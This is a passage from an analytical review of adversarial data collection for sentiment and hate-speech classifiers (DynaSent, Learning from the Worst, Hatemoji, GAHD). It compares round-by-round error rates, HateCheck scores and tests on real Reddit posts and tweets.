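| GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 90.6 | 89.0 | 74.0 |
| Human estimate | 88.0 | 90.0 | – |

GPT-4o, without fine-tuning, scored about the same on both rounds, whereas ELECTRA scored nine points lower on Round 2 than on Round 1. ELECTRA is much closer in size and design to the RoBERTa model that workers were trying to fool, so their sentences may have exposed weaknesses that the two models share. GPT-4o's far greater overall ability could explain the difference equally well.

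Fine-tuned GPT-4o scored 74.0 on SST-3, less than two points above Model 0's score in 2020. If most of SST-3's neutral labels are as doubtful as the relabelling suggests, even a very good classifier would be unlikely to score much higher.

Potts and colleagues said they would consider a round solved once a model's score was comparable to the human estimate, and would then use such models to create version 2. Fine-tuned GPT-4o passed the estimate on Round 1 and came within a point of it on Round 2. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so DynaSent is probably too easy to distinguish between the best models of late 2026. Potts and colleagues wrote in the datasheet that they hoped to add "many new rounds of data", but no version 2 seems to have followed. The release they describe on the dataset-sharing site Hugging Face is version 1.1, which corrects identification numbers and leaves the sentences unchanged.

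Researchers still use the existing rounds to test how well models handle unfamiliar data. According to the survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), DynaSent is one of the sentiment tests in BOSS, a benchmark that tests models on datasets they weren't trained on. The sentiment models are trained on Amazon reviews. If the labels for those reviews come from star ratings, as they did for Model 0, a low score on DynaSent could again reflect a different definition of "neutral" as well as a lack of robustness.

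## Hate speech: four rounds of attack and retraining

*Learning from the Worst* comes closest of the three projects to testing Kiela's hope for repeated data collection, because its researchers retrained the target model after each round. The later models did much better on the project's own tests and on HateCheck. But one round produced most of the gain on the final test, and a later comparison on Reddit posts found no improvement.

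### How the task changed from round to round

The 20 annotators wrote and checked the texts between September 2020 and January 2021. They earned £16 an hour, had at least half a day of training and met daily while working. Two experts on online hate supervised them. Vidgen and colleagues defined hate as abuse that targets group characteristics such as ethnic origin, religion, gender or sexual orientation. Insults aimed at an individual for other reasons did not count, nor did abuse of men, white people or heterosexuals. By this definition, 54% of the texts are hateful.

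The first target model, M1, was trained on 468,928 texts from 11 older datasets. M2's training data also included the texts from Round 1, M3's also included those from Round 2, and M4's also included those from Round 3. All four models were the same size.

In Round 1, annotators wrote whatever they thought would fool M1. In Round 2, they worked from a list of 22 known weaknesses. Ten were ways of hiding hate, such as rhetorical questions, misspelled slurs and hostile sentences that use the word "love". The other 12 were harmless kinds of text that classifiers often flag, including swearing, quoting hate to criticise it, and sentences such as "the black cat down the road really ruins the neighbourhood".

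For Round 3, annotators looked for hateful material on real websites and adapted it, making at least one substantial change. In Round 4, each annotator was also assigned a target group, such as Muslims or women. They read forums hostile to that group and also looked for harmless texts that were hard to classify, such as neutral discussions of the group.

Perturbations made up half of every round from the second onward. An annotator could reverse the label by turning hostility into praise ("It's wonderful having gay people round here") or by negating a hostile claim ("Muslims are not a threat to the UK"). The original and edited versions share most of their words, so a model that relies only on the name of a group will get one of them wrong. In 18 cases the edit did not reverse the label, and the researchers left those pairs in the dataset.

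### Falling error rates

These are the model error rates for each round:

| Round | Target model | Harmless texts | Hateful texts | All texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | M1 | 64.6% | 49.2% | 54.7% |
| 2 | M2 | 38.9% | 29.7% | 34.3% |
| 3 | M3 | 20.5% | 35.1% | 27.8% |
| 4 | M4 | 23.7% | 31.7% | 27.7% |

The rates come from a table in the paper. Vidgen and colleagues swap the two classes when they discuss it, but 65% of the Round 1 texts were hateful, so only the rates as given above produce the overall rate of 54.7%.

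M1 and M2 were wrong more often about harmless texts, while M3 and M4 were wrong more often about hateful ones. Across Rounds 2 to 4, implicit abuse and mockery, which the researchers call animosity, fooled the models 46.4% of the time, compared with 18.2% for threats.

Vidgen and colleagues argue that the falling rates understate the models' progress, because annotators became more skilled and wrote harder texts. That is plausible, but another change may have made the progress look greater than it was. The paper's overall averages add up only if the rates include perturbations, which annotators wrote without seeing the model's predictions. Round 1 had no perturbations, so some of the 20-point fall between the first two rounds may reflect a change in how annotators produced the texts.

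### Most of the gain came from Round 2

Fixed tests allow a better comparison, since every model labels the same texts. These are macro F1 scores, averaged over five training runs:

| Training data | Round 1 test | Round 2 test | Round 3 test | Round 4 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older datasets (M1) | 44.8 | 54.4 | 66.1 | 60.9 |
| Older datasets and Round 1 (M2) | 90.2 | 66.1 | 62.9 | 60.9 |
| Older datasets and Rounds 1–2 (M3) | 91.4 | 77.1 | 77.0 | 74.8 |
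| Older datasets and Rounds 1–3 (M4) | 92.0 | 78.0 | 75.9 | 76.0 |
| Round 2 only | 80.7 | 76.5 | 77.4 | 74.9 |
| Round 4 only | 72.3 | 76.8 | 77.2 | 69.6 |

M4 scored 15 points higher than M1 on the Round 4 test, even though annotators were trying to fool M4 in that round. This is stronger evidence of progress than DynaSent offers, because DynaSent's older model beat its successor on the test written to fool the successor. The hate speech researchers also kept texts that the target model had labelled correctly, so its score was not set in advance.

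Adding the Round 2 data to training produced 14 of the 15 points gained on the Round 4 test. Adding Round 1 had taught M2 to handle Round 1 texts but left its Round 4 score unchanged, and adding Round 3 raised the score by only one point. Being the target in Round 4 may have lowered M4's score on that round's test, although M3 was the target in Round 3 and still scored a point higher than M4 on the Round 3 test.

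A model trained only on Round 2, with about 8,000 texts, came within about a point of M4 on the Round 4 test. A model trained only on Round 4 scored lower on that test than the Round 2 model did. One possible reason is that about half of each test set came from annotators whose work was not in the training data. Each Round 4 annotator had an assigned target group, so the test may have covered groups that were rare in that round's training texts.

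It is hard to say why Round 2 was so useful. It introduced the list of weaknesses and the perturbations, and the annotators already had a round of practice. The researchers also found that M3 worked best when they repeated the Round 2 texts 100 times in its training data. They left training separate models on the original texts and the perturbations to future work.

The hate speech study also had no comparison group of trained annotators who wrote texts under the same conditions but without a model to fool. The randomised trial on question answering and the 20-round inference study both had such a group. The scores therefore show that trained writers, detailed instructions, perturbations and adversarial collection together produced useful training data, but not how much the adversarial part contributed.

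### What the HateCheck scores measure

On HateCheck, accuracy rose from 60% for M1 to 95% for M4. Perspective, a moderation tool from Google, scored 77%, the highest of the systems that HateCheck's creators had tested. It labelled 90% of the hateful cases correctly but only 48% of the harmless ones, while M4 labelled 95% and 93% correctly.

HateCheck is less independent of the project than an outside test should be. Vidgen and Waseem helped create it, and several of its categories closely match the weaknesses that annotators worked from in Round 2. Both lists include slurs with added spaces, hate phrased as a question, harmless swearing, abuse aimed at objects and quotations that criticise hate. Vidgen and colleagues acknowledged the risk of overlap and found 21 texts in their dataset that matched HateCheck cases, ignoring capital letters and punctuation.

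Twenty-one matches are too few to explain a 35-point rise, and the similarity between the lists cannot explain all of it either. M2 was trained only on the older datasets and Round 1, which was written before annotators received the list. It got 91% of the hateful cases and 67% of the harmless ones right, or about 84% overall. So about two-thirds of the improvement came from adding texts that annotators had written freely. M2 was worse than M1 on the harmless cases, but the later rounds corrected this.

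### Problems in the data

During Round 2, the researchers noticed that annotators were reusing sentence templates and changing only the name of the group, partly to cover many groups and partly to repeat a trick that had worked. Models learn such sentences easily, so the researchers banned them. They also told annotators to write more realistic content, because some had written unnatural sentences to fit the weakness they were assigned.

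Models were also learning the habits of particular annotators. Scores dropped substantially when the researchers tested on texts by people whose work was not in the training data, and they then included such texts in every test set. In Round 2, M4 scored 85.3 on the validation set, which contained only texts by familiar annotators, and 78.0 on the test set, where about half the texts came from new ones. Tuning on the validation data may explain part of that gap. For Round 4, the two scores were less than a point apart.

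Annotators agreed less as the texts became subtler. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, fell from 0.815 in Round 2 to 0.55 in Round 3 and 0.52 in Round 4. Over the same rounds, animosity rose from 15% to 29% of the hateful texts. Experts settled the disputed labels, but some of M4's remaining errors may be on texts that careful people would also disagree about. The researchers did not estimate how well humans would score on the tests, so it is unclear how much M4 could still improve.

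The most important limitation is that all the text is synthetic. Even in Rounds 3 and 4, annotators imitated online hate rather than copying it. The project's tests and HateCheck therefore provide little evidence of how well the models handle real online posts.

### Emoji and German

*Hatemoji* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) continued the project with three rounds of texts containing emoji. The first target model used a newer design called DeBERTa and was trained on the older datasets and all four earlier rounds of text. It scored 96% on HateCheck, but annotators fooled it more than 60% of the time. A typical trick was to replace the name of a group, or a violent verb, with an emoji.

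Retraining on only about 2,000 new texts, half of them perturbations, raised the model's F1 score on the emoji tests from 49 to 77, while its score on the earlier text rounds fell by a point. The next two rounds brought no further gain. In the original project, too, most of the improvement came from one round.

Kirk and colleagues tested the retrained models on harmless sentences made up of "My new manager is" and the name of a group. The models from the first two emoji rounds labelled fewer than half of these correctly.

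*Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators* (Goldzycher, Röttger and Schneider, 2024) adapted the method to German. Its dataset, GAHD, has 10,996 texts from four rounds. Annotators wrote freely in the first round. In the second, they mostly checked machine translations of texts from *Learning from the Worst* that the German model had misclassified. In the third, they checked newspaper sentences that the model had flagged as hate, and in the fourth, they edited earlier texts to reverse their labels.

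Adding GAHD to existing German training data raised macro F1 by 18 to 20 points on GAHD's own test set and on the German version of HateCheck. Scores on ordinary German datasets from the web fell slightly. As in the English project, the large gains were on texts that people had written to test or fool a classifier.

Goldzycher and colleagues also compared the rounds at equal size, more strictly than Vidgen and colleagues had. They added 800 texts from one round at a time to the web data and measured accuracy on the German HateCheck. Accuracy with the web data alone was 76.8%. No single round raised it by more than 2.8 points, but 800 texts drawn from all four rounds raised it by 9.8 points. Variety in the texts seems to have mattered more than any one method of collecting them.

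The translated texts lacked that variety. About three-quarters of them were hateful, and adding 800 of them to the training data made the model more likely to call anything about a minority hateful. Its accuracy on neutral statements about protected groups fell from 36% to about 4%. With the mixed sample, it rose to about 91% instead. The translations included only texts that had fooled the German model, so this result does not apply to the English dataset as a whole.

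### Tests on real posts

M4 is publicly available, and researchers still use it for comparison. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) tests it alongside GPT-5.1. *PersonaHate* (2026) compares a RoBERTa classifier trained on the dataset with newer systems such as Claude Opus 4.6.

Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025) made the most direct check on the project's claims in *Hatevolution*, where they tested four released classifiers from the project. The classifiers' HateCheck scores closely match those of M1 to M4, so these are almost certainly the same models. The table gives their macro F1 scores, with GPT-4o for comparison. HateXplain and the Implicit Hate Corpus are older datasets of social media posts, and the Reddit posts date from 2017 to 2022.

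| Test | M1 | M2 | M3 | M4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateCheck | 62.4 | 83.0 | 92.1 | 94.9 | 73.9 |
| The project's own tests | 58.3 | 70.2 | 81.2 | 81.0 | 57.3 |
| HateXplain | 69.9 | 69.9 | 71.0 | 70.8 | 57.3 |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | 61.5 | 63.8 | 61.8 | 64.9 | 48.2 |
| Reddit posts | 59.8 | 55.3 | 56.4 | 59.2 | 70.8 |

M4 gained more than 30 points over M1 on HateCheck and more than 20 on the project's own tests. On the two older datasets it gained one to three points, and on the Reddit posts it scored slightly lower than M1. M1 had trained on no adversarial examples from this project, although Di Bonaventura and colleagues describe it as having trained on fewer adversarial examples than the others. The three rounds of adversarial data used to train M4 therefore brought no gain on the Reddit posts.

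Different definitions of hate speech may explain part of this. The Reddit posts come from a collection of "online attacks", which may include personal insults that the project taught its models to treat as harmless. Definitions also complicate the comparison with GPT-4o. The researchers asked it whether each text was "respectful" or "toxic", so it could lose points on HateCheck for calling a rude but harmless sentence toxic.

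*HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested M4 on a random sample of 20,000 English tweets posted on 21 September 2022. Only about 0.4% were hateful. The paper used average precision, which measures how well a model ranks hateful tweets above the rest. A perfect ranking scores 100%, and a random one would score about 0.4% on this sample.

| Model | HateCheck | English tweets |
|---|---|---|
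| M4 | 98.7% | 4.2% (± 2.2) |
| Perspective | 95.1% | 10.1% (± 3.5) |
| BERTweet, trained for hate speech | 82.2% | 9.0% (± 3.9) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88.5% | 4.6% |

M4 was the best of these models on HateCheck and the worst on the tweets, although the margins of error on the tweets are wide because so few of them were hateful. Tonneau and colleagues also classed hatred of political groups as hate speech, and it was common in the English tweets. The list of groups in *Learning from the Worst* has no political ones, so M4 was unlikely to recognise this kind of hate.

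Another difficulty is that hate speech is rare. If M4 performed as it did on HateCheck, catching 95% of hateful texts and wrongly flagging 7% of harmless ones, then among 100,000 tweets it would correctly flag 380 and wrongly flag almost 7,000. The real number of false alarms should be lower, because most tweets are easier to judge than HateCheck's harmless cases. But researchers can't measure how serious this problem is with a dataset in which half the texts are hateful.

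The German results are more encouraging. A classifier trained on GAHD scored 19.3% on German tweets, about the same as Perspective's 18.8%, while the next best public model scored 8.5%. The GAHD classifier may owe some of its lead over that model to its base model, which is about three times the size of most of the other classifiers' base models. Tonneau and colleagues did not test the same model without GAHD, so how much the adversarial data contributed is unknown.
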